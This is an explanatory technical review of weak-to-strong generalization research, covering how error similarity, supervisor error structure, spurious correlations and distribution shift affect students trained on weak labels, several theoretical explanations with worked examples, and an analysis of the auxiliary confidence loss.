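Observed agreement is the probability that the two models give the same answer when each samples its answer from its output probabilities. Chance agreement is the agreement expected between two models with the same accuracies but unrelated mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, for example, models with accuracies of 70% and 75% would both be right 52.5% of the time and both be wrong 7.5% of the time, so chance agreement is 60%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, the similarity is (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. A similarity of 0 means their mistakes overlap no more than expected by chance.

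Goel and colleagues paired four supervisors of one to three billion parameters with three students of seven to nine billion. They trained each of the 12 pairs on 15 of the language tasks from the 2023 experiments, using the auxiliary confidence loss rather than plain fine-tuning. Students gained less when they were more similar to their supervisor before training, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between the two models. Controlling for that difference weakened it to −0.35, which is still statistically significant but corresponds to only about 12% of the remaining variation.

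Gain here means improvement over the student's own starting accuracy, which PGR leaves out. The averages over all 180 runs were as follows.

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student after training on weak labels | 82.5% |
| Ceiling, same model trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Ceiling if the student also had all the supervisor's knowledge | 89.2% |

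In the last row, a question counts as answerable if either the supervisor or the ceiling model gets it right. PGR calculated from these averages is about 0.46 with the usual ceiling and 0.33 with the higher one.

Goel and colleagues then separated the test questions by which models answered them correctly. On questions the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the trained student was correct 71.9% of the time, which they attribute to elicitation. On questions the supervisor got right and the ceiling model got wrong, the student was correct 42.2% of the time, and they conclude that it had gained knowledge from the supervisor.

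The 71.9% figure fits well with the idea that weak labels draw out what the student already knows, although the student may have answered some of those questions correctly before training. It is hard to tell how much of the 42.2% came from the supervisor without a comparison to a second copy trained on correct labels. That copy would also get some of the first copy's mistakes right, because a model can answer a close yes-or-no question correctly by luck, and two training runs of the same model will differ on some close questions.

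The paper also reports that models' mistakes are becoming more alike. Among 130 public language models, those with higher accuracy on two difficult benchmarks made more similar mistakes, even when Goel and colleagues compared only models from different developers. If similarity does reduce the gain, capable models may have less to learn from each other's labels. Goel and colleagues say they have shown only a correlation between similarity and gain. Establishing a cause would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

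### Which errors reach the student

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze the choice of supervisor mathematically. They assume that the student is a linear learner, such as a linear probe on a frozen model, and they use mean squared error. In the main case, the student learns the function closest to the supervisor's labels among those it can represent.

A student that can fit only straight lines illustrates the idea. If the supervisor's answers wiggle around the truth, the line averages out the wiggle. If they have the wrong slope, the line copies the slope. The supervisor's error therefore has a part that the student filters out and a part that it inherits:

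supervisor's error = inherited part + filtered part

student's error = inherited part + error with correct labels

gain = filtered part − error with correct labels

Even a student trained on correct labels can make errors, because it may be unable to represent the truth exactly, just as a straight line cannot follow a curve. Li and Cai give an example of two cases that look the same if we judge the supervisors by their own errors.

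| | Mostly filterable errors | Mostly imitable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited part | 1 | 4 |
| Filtered part | 4 | 1 |
| Supervisor's error | 5 | 5 |
| Student's error with correct labels | 2 | 2 |
| Student's error with weak labels | 3 | 6 |
| Gain | 2 | −1 |

The same labels can thus be good for one student and bad for another. A large language model can represent almost anything, so the errors it filters out are presumably those it does not readily learn from limited fine-tuning. The difficulty larger models seemed to have fitting smaller models' errors would be an example.

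Li and Cai prove that we can't, in general, work out the inherited part from unlabelled data by training students and comparing their predictions with the supervisors'. They construct two supervisors and two possible versions of the truth that can't be told apart without correct labels. Under one version, training on supervisor 1's labels gives a gain of −1 and training on supervisor 2's gives 3; under the other, the figures are reversed. Any method without correct labels will, in one of these cases, be wrong at least half the time about whether training helps, no matter how much unlabelled data it has.

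A small number of correct labels can be enough to decide how much weight to give each supervisor. With m supervisors, there are at most m − 1 unknown quantities to estimate (four for five supervisors), regardless of how many features the student uses.

In a simulation, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions. It was 0.34 when errors had structure, so accuracy then predicted value only weakly. All the paper's experiments are synthetic, and Li and Cai leave open how often accuracy is misleading in practice. The theory covers ordinary fine-tuning, in which the student's representations change, only as an approximation.

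### A supervisor that relies on the background

Spurious features are a common source of patterned errors. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs, most waterbirds appear against water and most land birds against land, so a model can score well by relying on the background. This shortcut fails on the minority group, the birds in unusual surroundings.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, ask how the gain depends on the size of this group. The minority's share can differ between the supervisor's labelled training data (call it ℓ), the unlabelled data that the supervisor labels for the student (u) and the test data (t). They analyse a regression problem in which the supervisor's representation mixes the relevant features with the group features more heavily than the student's does. In the simplest case, with plenty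 of weak labels and two models that represent the groups in unrelated ways, the errors are proportional to

supervisor: p + s·(t − ℓ)²

student: 1 + s·(u − ℓ)²

Here p is at least 2 and grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of the groups, and s measures how far apart the groups are in that representation.

If u equals ℓ, the student always outperforms its supervisor, because the student's error is 1 and the supervisor's is at least 2. If they differ, the student can do worse than its supervisor even with unlimited weak labels. For example, if the supervisor is trained with a minority share of 0.4, the student's data have a share of 0.1, and the test set is balanced, then the supervisor's error is p + 0.01s and the student's is 1 + 0.09s. The student no longer outperforms the supervisor once s reaches 12.5(p − 1). With p = 2, this happens when the groups are about 3.5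 standard deviations apart.

Because its representation is simpler, the student in effect averages the supervisor's answers over the groups in the unlabelled data. The supervisor's estimates are most reliable at the mix of groups it trained on, so the student picks up more of the supervisor's error when the unlabelled data has a different mix.

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on four image datasets, including Waterbirds, with supervisor and student pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. They trained only the final classification layer. With a supervisor trained on balanced data, the student gained more as its own data became more balanced. With a supervisor trained on the original, imbalanced data, the gain was positive when the student's data had the same imbalance, but it shrank as they made the student's data more balanced. The supervisor was the same throughout, so the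 shrinking gain means the student became less accurate. In these experiments, then, balancing the student's data, which someone might do to compensate for a biased supervisor, made the student worse.

One proposed remedy is to retrain the student on the examples where it is most confident, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less severely. This raised average accuracy for 67 of 70 combinations of models and data. When the supervisor was biased and the student's data balanced, selecting by confidence tended to drop minority examples, so part of the improvement probably came from restoring the supervisor's imbalance.

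### Supervisors faced with unfamiliar data

The supervisor's training data can differ from the student's in more than the share of one group. For example, a radiologist used to one kind of scanner may misread images from another. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* studies cases where the student is trained and tested on the same kind of data, but the supervisor was trained on a different kind. The paper measures the shift by how much higher the supervisor's average loss is on the student's training data than on its own.

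In one experiment, the supervisor learned from ordinary ImageNet photographs and then labelled photographs that had been corrupted in one of 19 ways. The student was less accurate than its supervisor on 11 of the 19 kinds of corruption. Perhaps the corruption made the supervisor's mistakes more regular, and so easier to learn. The supervisor's lower accuracy on corrupted images does not explain the result by itself, since PGR compares the student with that same supervisor on those same images. Training a student on labels with random errors at the same rate, as in the 2023 tests, could check whether regularity matters.

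Unfamiliar data also made the choice of supervisor more important. Across 20 weak models that differed only in their random starting point, accuracy varied much more on shifted data than on familiar data. The paper's method, RAVEN, therefore trains the student on a weighted average of several supervisors' labels and adjusts the weights during training. The weight could go to whichever supervisor happens to resemble the untrained student, so the student starts with only the examples on which all the supervisors agree.

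In most cases, RAVEN gave the most accurate supervisor the largest weight, even without correct labels. This is consistent with Li and Cai, who show only that no such method can work in every case. RAVEN depends on the supervisors being mostly right when they all agree. If they make the same mistakes, the student begins its training on those mistakes. Supervisors that differ only in their random starting point seem especially likely to have this problem.

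## Why a student can outperform its teacher

A student can become more accurate than its teacher even though it is trained to reproduce the teacher's answers. Random errors in those answers cancel out during training, but in many experiments students also beat teachers whose errors followed a pattern. Since 2024, theorists have offered several explanations. In some, the student cannot reproduce the teacher's errors. In others it could, but copying them would make its other answers worse or take more training than it gets.

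### The closest point to the teacher

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) uses much the same setup as Li and Cai. The student trains a final linear layer, or another simple function, on top of a frozen representation. It learns the function closest to the teacher's among those it can express, measured by the average squared difference between outputs. The misfit is the distance that remains after training.

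Their theorem needs two assumptions about the student's set. It must be convex, which means that it contains every weighted average of any two functions in it. Linear functions meet this condition. It must also contain the truth, so that some setting of the final layer would give the correct answer on every input. Then

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

There is no assumption about the teacher, whose errors may be as systematic as you like.

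The proof takes a few lines. Write g for the truth, w for the teacher and s for the student. Let ⟨a, b⟩ be the average of a times b over all inputs, and |a|² be ⟨a, a⟩. Expanding the teacher's error gives

|w − g|² = |w − s|² + |s − g|² + 2⟨w − s, s − g⟩

The first two terms on the right are the misfit and the student's error, so it is enough to show that the last term is not negative. Move the student a small fraction t of the way towards the truth, to s + t(g − s). This function is also in the set because the set is convex, and it can't be closer to the teacher than s, which is the closest. Therefore

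|w − s|² − 2t⟨w − s, g − s⟩ + t²|g − s|² ≥ |w − s|²

If we cancel |w − s|², divide by t and let t shrink to zero, we get ⟨w − s, g − s⟩ ≤ 0, which is the same as ⟨w − s, s − g⟩ ≥ 0.

With an unrestricted linear layer, the student can also move directly away from the truth without leaving its set. By the same argument, the last term is exactly zero, so the gain equals the misfit.

Suppose there are only three inputs, and the student's representation forces its third answer to be 0. The teacher answers (0.6, 0.3, 0.5), so the closest the student can get is (0.6, 0.3, 0). The table shows the results for two possible sets of true answers, as sums of squared differences. Dividing by three gives the averages.

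| | Truth inside the student's set | Truth outside the student's set |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0.8) |
| Misfit | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Teacher's error | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Student's error | 0.25 | 0.89 |

If the truth is (1, 0, 0), the student's limitation removes an error, and the gain is 0.25, equal to the misfit. If the truth is (1, 0, 0.8), the same limitation removes a value the teacher had nearly right. The labels, the student and the misfit are identical in both cases, so we could not tell them apart without correct labels or some knowledge of the student's representation. In both cases the student also copies the teacher's errors on the first two inputs, because nothing prevents it from doing so.

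The misfit in the theorem is the smallest the student can achieve. A student that ignored the labels and answered (0.6, 0.9, 0) would have a larger misfit, 0.61, but with the truth at (1, 0, 0) its error would be 0.97. So the theorem gives no reason to make a given student disagree with its labels more than it has to.

Charikar and colleagues also prove a version of the result for when the truth lies a small distance ε outside the student's set. This version adds an error term proportional to √ε, along with terms that shrink as the number of weak labels grows. The square root makes the bound sensitive to small violations of the assumption that the truth lies inside the set, since an ε of 0.01 adds 0.1 times a constant.

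The theorem also explains the 2023 student probes that gained almost nothing. They could reproduce their teachers exactly, so their smallest possible misfit was zero.

### When disagreement measures a loss

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on synthetic data. They pretrained a two-layer network as the teacher's representation and an eight-layer network as the student's, then fine-tuned only a linear layer on each. Over 100 new tasks, the gain almost exactly equaled the misfit, even though the student's representation was not perfect. The gain also tracked the misfit when they predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility, and when they scored essays with small language models.

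They then reversed the roles, making the deeper network the teacher and the shallower one the student. The teacher's labels were now nearly correct, so where the student disagreed, it was mostly wrong. The plots mirrored the earlier ones, with the misfit measuring how much accuracy the student had lost.

The same reversal happened without swapping the networks when pretraining data were scarce. With five pretraining tasks of 250 examples each, instead of ten tasks of 2,000, the deeper network learned a worse representation than the shallower one. A larger model is therefore not necessarily stronger in the sense the theorem requires. Disagreement is evidence of a gain only if we have reason to think the student's representation can express the truth. This condition also limits the use of disagreement to predict gains without correct labels.

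The results on molecules show that a real task can be far from meeting the theorem's assumptions. For each teacher, the theorem's upper limit on the student's error is the teacher's error minus the misfit. With one teacher on the FreeSolv dataset, this limit averaged −0.16, which is impossible for a squared error, and the student's actual error was about 5.0. The small samples may explain some of this discrepancy. Choosing the student with the lowest limit still picked the best of eight on the other two datasets, but not on FreeSolv.

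### From squared error to cross-entropy

Classifiers normally train with cross-entropy, not squared error. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to a wide family of losses called Bregman divergences. One member is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for two probabilities p and q of the answer yes is

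KL(p‖q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Cross-entropy training on soft labels minimises KL(teacher‖student), apart from a constant that depends only on the labels. But the proof works in the other direction, with the student first. The order matters because the divergence is not symmetric. If the teacher's probability is 0.9 and the student's is 0.5, KL(teacher‖student) is about 0.37 and KL(student‖teacher) about 0.51. A student that minimises KL(student‖teacher) over a convex set containing the truth satisfies

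student's cross-entropy ≤ teacher's cross-entropy − KL(student‖teacher)

where both cross-entropies are measured against the truth.

Convexity is another obstacle. A linear probe for classification passes its result through a sigmoid, a curve that turns any number into a probability, and averaging the probabilities from two such probes usually gives a function that no single probe could produce. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of k probes (100 in most experiments), which adds an error term proportional to 1/√k. Their guarantee applies to this modified training procedure and does not cover plain fine-tuning.

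In experiments with this procedure on four language datasets, the smallest GPT-2 model was the teacher and three larger GPT-2 models were the students. Every student had a lower test loss than its teacher. Larger students had higher misfit and lower test loss. The same trend held on images, with AlexNet as the teacher and DINO models as students.

However, the gain was consistently smaller than the misfit. Under the theorem, it should have been at least as large, up to the error term. Mulgund and Pabbaraju attributed much of this discrepancy to the truth lying outside the students' sets, because even students trained on correct labels kept a noticeable test loss. When they scored teacher and student against the predictions of the best strong model instead of the truth, the gain matched the misfit more closely. This substitution forces the target into the student's set, so the closer match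 supports the theorem but doesn't show that its assumption holds for real tasks.

The guarantee also applies to loss rather than accuracy, and a student can lower its loss by becoming less confident in its wrong answers without correcting any of them.

### Correct labels on similar inputs

In the projection theorem, the student corrects the teacher's errors that it can't reproduce. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) instead consider a student that could copy any single wrong label but tends to give similar inputs the same answer.

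Their running example is a rule for classifying film reviews. It labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appears more often. It gives no label if the counts are equal, including when neither word appears. So the student must cope with wrong labels on some reviews and no labels on others.

Two inputs are neighbours if they are similar in some chosen sense, for example if one paraphrases the other. Suppose ten positive reviews are all neighbours, and the rule labels seven of them positive and three negative. A student that gives all ten the same answer disagrees with three labels if it answers positive and with seven if it answers negative. Answering positive gives a lower training loss, so the student learns to do that and corrects the three wrong labels. It would not correct the errors if the rule had mislabelled seven of the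 ten.

The general condition, which Lang and colleagues call expansion, requires mislabelled inputs to have enough correctly labelled neighbours. Among inputs whose true answer is positive, any sufficiently large group that makes up a share p of the correctly labelled inputs must have neighbours that include a share greater than c·p of the mislabelled ones, for some constant c. If the student is right on the group and gives neighbours the same answer, it is right on those mislabelled inputs too. The theorem requires expansion only for groups that the student could produce by being right on some inputs and wrong on others.

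Let α be the share of labels that are wrong, which must be below one half. For a student that always gives neighbours the same answer and does not disagree with too many labels, Lang and colleagues prove that

student's error ≤ disagreement with the labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Suppose α is 0.2, c is 0.8 and the student disagrees with 20% of the labels. The student's error is then at most 0.16, slightly better than the teacher's 0.20. Without expansion, we could say only that the error is at most 0.40, since every disagreement might be a new mistake. A student that corrected every wrong label and copied the rest would disagree with a share α of the labels. For such a student, the formula gives a limit below the teacher's error only if c is more than two thirds.

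A student can similarly learn to answer inputs that have no labels. If a review contains neither word but has labelled neighbours, a consistent student gives it the answer it learned for them. Lang and colleagues get a tighter guarantee by assuming that groups of unlabelled inputs have enough wrongly labelled neighbours as well as enough correctly labelled ones. A student that makes many mistakes on unlabelled inputs must then disagree with many correct labels, and one that gets them right must disagree with some wrong labels. We can therefore learn something about the student's accuracy on unlabelled inputs from how well it fits the labels.

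The theorems also cover a student that gives most inputs the same answer it gives most of their neighbours, provided the expansion does not depend on a few unusual neighbours. This matters because ordinary training rarely makes a model consistent on every paraphrase.

Lang and colleagues tested the rule on IMDb film reviews. They trained a linear classifier on frozen representations from SentenceBERT, a language model that turns text into vectors, and estimated c using paraphrases generated by language models. The errors below are the worst of five training runs.

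| True sentiment | Estimated c | Rule's error | Limit on student's error | Student's error, labelled reviews | Student's error, unlabelled reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% | 16% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% | 29% |

The limits come from a tighter form of the bound above. As this bound predicts, the student corrected many of the wrong labels on negative reviews, where c was high, but made no net corrections on positive reviews. In both classes, it did much better than guessing on unlabeled reviews. But c is the lowest value that a search found, and the true minimum could be lower, which would weaken the guarantee. The teacher was also a two-word rule, whose mistakes may be easier to correct than those of a language model that understands some of the text.

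The representation also matters. A classifier that only counts words could give all its weight to "incredible" and "horrible". It would fit the labels perfectly but have no basis for classifying reviews without those words, so replacing "horrible" with a synonym would change its answer.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) builds on this theory with the idea of overlap points, which are inputs that contain both an easy pattern and a hard one. The teacher uses the easy pattern to label these inputs correctly, and the student can learn the hard pattern from them. The student can then apply the hard pattern to inputs that lack the easy one.

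### Errors that take longer to learn

A student may also outperform its teacher because training stops before it has learned the teacher's errors. Medvedev and colleagues studied this in 2025 with random feature networks. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) describes and extends their results.

A random feature network has a hidden layer with fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the output layer. The teacher has a limited number of hidden neurons and fits the truth as well as those neurons can, so all its errors come from its small size. The student has so many neurons that it could reproduce the teacher exactly. Its output starts at zero, and it trains on the teacher's answers.

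We can break the teacher's answers into patterns that the student learns at different speeds. After training for a time t, the student has learned a share 1 − e^(−ψt) of a pattern with speed ψ. At t = 5, this share is about 99% for a pattern with speed 1 and 5% for one with speed 0.01. Simpler patterns are generally faster. If the truth consists of fast patterns and most of the teacher's errors lie in slow ones, the student will at some point have learned the truth but few of the errors. With unlimited training, every share approaches 100% and the student becomes a copy of its teacher.

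Even with the best stopping time, the gain has a limit. Medvedev and colleagues prove that, when the truth is scaled so that its average square is 1, the student's squared error is at least the square of the teacher's squared error. A teacher with a squared error of 0.1 can produce a student with a squared error of 0.01 at best, a reduction of 90%. If the teacher's squared error is 0.5, the best possible reduction is 50%.

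The limit on the student's improvement is easiest to see when the truth is a single pattern. A teacher with an error of 0.1 then outputs 0.9 times the truth plus an unrelated remainder with an average square of 0.09, since (1 − 0.9)² + 0.09 = 0.10. Stopping the student's training early can remove the remainder, but it can't restore the missing tenth of the truth, because the student only learns a share of what is in the teacher's answers. This leaves an error of (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. This error may matter less for yes-or-no tasks, where 0.9 times the truth has the correct sign and so gives the right answer.

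Oliveira and Paquette find that a student stopped at a suitable time reaches this limit, up to a constant factor, when the truth is a single kind of pattern and the teacher has enough neurons to learn it. When the truth mixes simple and complex patterns, the student may fall short of the limit because the patterns need different stopping times. Their formulas use an approximation that they have not proved for these networks, though it closely matches their simulations. The theory does not show how to choose a stopping time without correct labels.

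### Weak labels can change the representation

The explanations so far assume that the student's representation is fixed. In the 2023 language experiments, fine-tuning changed the whole model, so training on the weak labels could also have made the relevant concept more salient.

Burns and colleagues tested this with linear probes. They trained the probes on correct labels to measure how easily a simple classifier could read the right answer from the model's activations, rather than to find a usable training method. On language tasks, a probe on the base model was 72% accurate. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels and then trained a new probe, it was 78% accurate. Fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels gave 82%.

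Fine-tuning on the weak labels therefore closed six points of the ten-point gap between probing the base model and full fine-tuning. It made the correct answer easier to read from the model, even though many of the labels were wrong. We would expect this if fine-tuning brings out a concept the model already has.

Part of the rise may instead come from the supervisor's answer, which is correlated with the correct one. Fine-tuning on weak labels also makes the supervisor's answer easier for a probe to read, and the probe could combine it with information already accessible in the base model. Comparing the probes only on questions the supervisor got wrong would help show how much of the improvement came from this.

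### Finding a direction within a known subspace

Two papers from May 2026 try to explain what pretraining contributes. In *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Awano and Suzuki (2026) study a student whose representation changes over many training steps. They model a reward as a sum of several tasks, each depending on one direction in the input space. For a given task, pretraining has narrowed the search to a subspace with s dimensions, far fewer than the d dimensions of the whole space, but the student has not yet learned which direction in that subspace matters. The weak teacher is a small network that has already learned the direction for one task.

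The student draws inputs mostly from the subspace for that task, and the teacher scores them. Training then clips the scores and applies a nonlinear function, which makes the direction easier to detect. Awano and Suzuki prove that a substantial share of the student's neurons for the task learn the direction in about s^1.5 steps, regardless of d. Neurons for other tasks keep the directions they learned in pretraining, provided those tasks have more neurons or carry less weight in the reward.

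By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning on correct labels, with inputs drawn from the whole space, can make the student forget other tasks if their directions resemble the target. A simulation with 1,024 dimensions and a subspace of 128 agreed with both results. After 10,000 steps of training with the weak teacher, the successful target neurons had a correlation of about 0.95 with the correct direction, and the neurons for the other task had barely moved. With ordinary fine-tuning, the neurons for the other task drifted most of the way to the target direction before the target neurons learned it.

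The comparison does not show that weak labels are better than correct ones, because the two procedures also use different inputs and only the one with the weak teacher transforms the labels. Correct labels might work at least as well with the same transformation and inputs from the same subspace.

The student in this theory outperforms its teacher overall because it keeps skills for other tasks that the specialised teacher never had. This is a narrower sense of outperforming than a positive PGR implies, because the theorem does not guarantee that the student finds the target task's direction more accurately than the teacher did. Awano and Suzuki also do not analyse how the student's output layer learns, and they require the target function to be symmetric, meaning that it gives the same value at z and −z.

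### A starting point close to the truth

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that pretraining matters because it puts the student close enough to the truth for weak labels to help. In the paper's model, the correct answer depends on a single direction in the input space, and the teacher uses a wrong direction that is correlated with the correct one.

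A student that starts from a random direction has almost no correlation with the true direction. In 10,000 dimensions, the correlation is typically around 0.01, an angle of more than 89 degrees. The paper considers functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend, which give such a student very little signal to learn from. If the number of training examples grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions, the student makes essentially no progress, even with correct labels.

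Yao and colleagues model pretraining as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. If this direction is close enough to the truth, the student starts where training pulls it towards the truth. The weak labels add a bias that can push it away. If μ measures the strength of the pull and φ is the largest possible size of the bias, their inequality guarantees that the pull outweighs the bias while the student's distance from the truth is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves at first, then levels off at an error that depends on the teacher.

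This result requires the inputs to have a dominant direction that is easy to detect and relevant to the task. The teacher's bias and the training steps must also be small enough. The guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from the truth in the three calculated cases, although in simulations students could start as far as about 50 degrees away. The bound guarantees that the student stays near the truth, but does not by itself guarantee that the student is nearer than every possible teacher. In a long simulation, the student first overtook its teacher and then slowly drifted back towards the teacher's error.

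They also tested real language models at many stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B as students. The teachers were models from the same families with about one billion parameters, which labelled which of two responses was more helpful or harmless. Students from the earliest stages, such as roughly the first 15 versions of Pythia, did not outperform their teachers. Later students did, until their accuracy levelled off and began to fluctuate.

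This is good evidence that the student needs useful features, but it does not favour this theory over the others. An early version of a model can't represent the correct answer well, so the projection theorem would not guarantee a gain either. Yao and colleagues also report that the accuracy of linear probes on a pretrained model closely tracked the accuracy of the student trained from it, with an R² of about 0.90 for Pythia on harmlessness. This is less surprising given that the student was a linear layer on the same frozen model.

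### Where the explanations disagree

The theories differ most clearly on what happens if training continues until the student fits the weak labels as well as it can.

| Explanation | Further training on weak labels | Tests on language models |
|---|---|---|
| The student can't express the errors | The gain remains | BERT and GPT-2 models |
| Correct neighbours outweigh wrong labels | The gain remains if the student treats neighbours alike | SentenceBERT |
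| The student learns the errors later | The gain disappears | None |
| Pretraining narrows the search to a subspace | The theory does not cover this | None |
| Pretraining starts the student near the truth | The gain shrinks in simulation | Pythia and OLMo models |

The 2023 experiments suggest that more than one of these processes is at work. Some students did well at first and then picked up their teachers' errors, which fits the random feature theory. But large students trained without early stopping often still outperformed their teachers, so they had not become exact copies.

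The theories also differ on whether pretraining is necessary. A random feature student can outperform its teacher without pretraining. Yao and colleagues describe pretraining as essential, but they limit this claim to language models and acknowledge that gains can arise without it in some settings. The difference is partly due to the tasks, because random feature networks learn simple patterns easily, whereas Yao and colleagues chose functions that are particularly hard to learn from a random start.

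The language model tests in the table all trained only linear layers on frozen activations, whereas the 2023 language experiments trained the whole model. Of the results above, only the probe experiment shows how weak labels affect a language model's representation when training can change it.

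## The auxiliary confidence loss

Plain fine-tuning penalises the student for every disagreement with a weak label, even when the student is right. To counter this, Burns and colleagues added an auxiliary confidence loss, a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions. It was the most effective remedy they tried on the language tasks, and it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% at the widest gap between supervisor and student. But the term contains no information about which predictions are correct, so it can strengthen wrong answers as well as right ones. In later tests, other researchers have found much smaller gains and a few large declines.

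### A target made of two answers

The loss for one example is

L = (1 − α)·CE(f, f_w) + α·CE(f, f̂)

Here f is the student's predicted probability that the answer is yes, f_w is the weak label, and f̂ is f rounded to 0 or 1. CE(f, y) is the cross-entropy between f and a label y. The weight α determines how much the student's own answer counts. When α is 0, this is plain fine-tuning, and when α is 1, the weak labels have no effect.

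Cross-entropy is linear in the label y, so a weighted average of two such losses equals a single loss on the averaged label:

L = CE(f, m), where m = (1 − α)·f_w + α·f̂

The student therefore trains on a target m that mixes the weak label with its own rounded answer. Each training step treats m as fixed and changes the student's log-odds, log(f/(1 − f)), in proportion to m − f. The prediction moves towards yes when m is greater than f and towards no when m is less than f.

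In the two invented examples below, α is 0.75 and the correct answer is yes. For simplicity, the threshold for rounding predictions is fixed at 0.5.

| | Label wrong, student right | Label right, student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Weak label, f_w | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Student's prediction, f | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Rounded prediction, f̂ | 1 | 0 |
| Mixed target, m | 0.80 | 0.225 |
| Push from plain fine-tuning, f_w − f | −0.50 | +0.60 |
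| Push from the confidence loss, m − f | +0.10 | −0.075 |

In the left column, the target is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.80. Plain fine-tuning would pull the prediction down towards the label, 0.2, but the confidence loss moves it up, closer to the truth.

In the right column, the target is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.225. The weak label is correct and fairly confident, but the student still moves away from it.

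Nothing in the formula distinguishes the two columns. We should expect the loss to help when the student is usually right in a disagreement, and to do harm when the supervisor is usually right.

### Why early answers stick

With the threshold at 0.5 and α above 0.5, an example's own loss cannot move the student's prediction across the threshold. If the prediction is above 0.5, f̂ is 1 and the target is at least α. If the prediction is below 0.5, f̂ is 0 and the target is at most 1 − α. In both cases the target is on the same side of 0.5 as the prediction. With α at 0.75, for example, every target is either at least 0.75 or at most 0.25, whatever the weak label.

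With a weak label of 0.2, the student's prediction therefore settles at 0.80 if it starts above the threshold and at 0.05 if it starts below. The loss is lower at 0.05 (about 0.20, against 0.50 at 0.80), so agreeing with the label is the better solution. But a student that starts at 0.7 can't reach it in small steps, because each step raises its prediction toward 0.80.

Burns and colleagues do not apply the full weight from the start. They raise α steadily from 0 over the first 20% of training, up to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. While α is below 0.5, a weak label can still overturn the student's answer, but it has to be increasingly confident to do so. For a prediction above 0.5, the target falls below 0.5 only if

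f_w < (0.5 − α)/(1 − α)

For the target to fall below 0.5, the label must be below 0.5 when α is 0, below about 0.33 when α is 0.25, and below about 0.17 when α is 0.4. When α reaches 0.5, even a label of 0 gives a target of exactly 0.5. The largest students reach an α of 0.5 after about 13% of training, and the others after 20%.

This warm-up is presumably important. The researchers initialized the student's yes-or-no output layer from the weights the model used to predict the characters "0" and "1", which gives only a rough starting point. Rounding the student's first predictions and training on them at full weight could reinforce answers that are close to arbitrary. The student first needs some training on the weak labels, which indicate the task, before its own answers get more weight.

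After the warm-up, the loss tends to entrench whatever answers the student is giving by then, true or not. Those answers can still change, because updates on other examples alter the same parameters and can push a prediction across the threshold. These indirect effects are probably large. The students went through the language datasets only twice, so each example produced just two updates of its own, and when the warm-up ended they had not yet seen 60% of the examples. The loss therefore entrenches the rule the student learned from the early examples more than it entrenches individual answers.

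### Half of every batch

Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold for each batch of 32 examples at the median of the student's predictions, rather than at 0.5, so that exactly half of the batch rounds to 1.

Setting the threshold at the batch median keeps the added term from reinforcing a general lean towards one answer. Suppose four predictions in a batch are 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. With a threshold of 0.5, they all round to 1, and the added term pushes the student towards answering yes to everything. With the median of 0.65 as the threshold, the first two round to 0 and the last two to 1, so the term pushes the student to separate the examples from each other.

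The median threshold can also round a prediction above 0.5 down to 0, or one below 0.5 up to 1. In a batch with a median of 0.75, a prediction of 0.7 rounds to 0. If the weak label is 0.2, the target is then 0.05, whereas it would be 0.80 if the prediction rounded to 1. This is another way for an answer to change after the warm-up, and it depends on the rest of the batch rather than on any new evidence about the example.

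The method assumes that half of the correct answers are yes. This was true of the language datasets because the researchers had balanced them, although the number of yes answers in a random batch of 32 still typically differs from 16 by about three. The assumption would cause much larger errors on a seriously unbalanced task. If only 10% of the correct answers are yes, a typical batch contains about three of them, but the median rounds 16 predictions to 1, so at least 13 of these are wrong. An example whose answer is no, with a good weak label of 0.05, could end up with a target of about 0.76.

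For such tasks, Burns and colleagues recommend estimating the share of each class from the weak supervisor's predictions. This method doesn't assume that the classes are equal in size, but it relies on the supervisor to get their shares right. Suppose 10% of programs are unsafe and the code reviewers flag only 5%. A threshold that matches the reviewers' share would classify at least half of the unsafe programs as safe, even if the student ranked every program correctly.

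The balancing step made little difference for most datasets and model pairs, but it improved results significantly in a few cases. The researchers consider it practical only for classification with few classes. They also mention that confidence terms worked poorly on highly unbalanced training data and without the balancing step.

### What the loss changed in 2023

With the auxiliary confidence loss, GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model performed close to GPT-3.5 on the language tasks, even though this pairing had the widest gap between student and supervisor. On many datasets, the largest students recovered almost the whole performance gap, even with the smallest supervisors.

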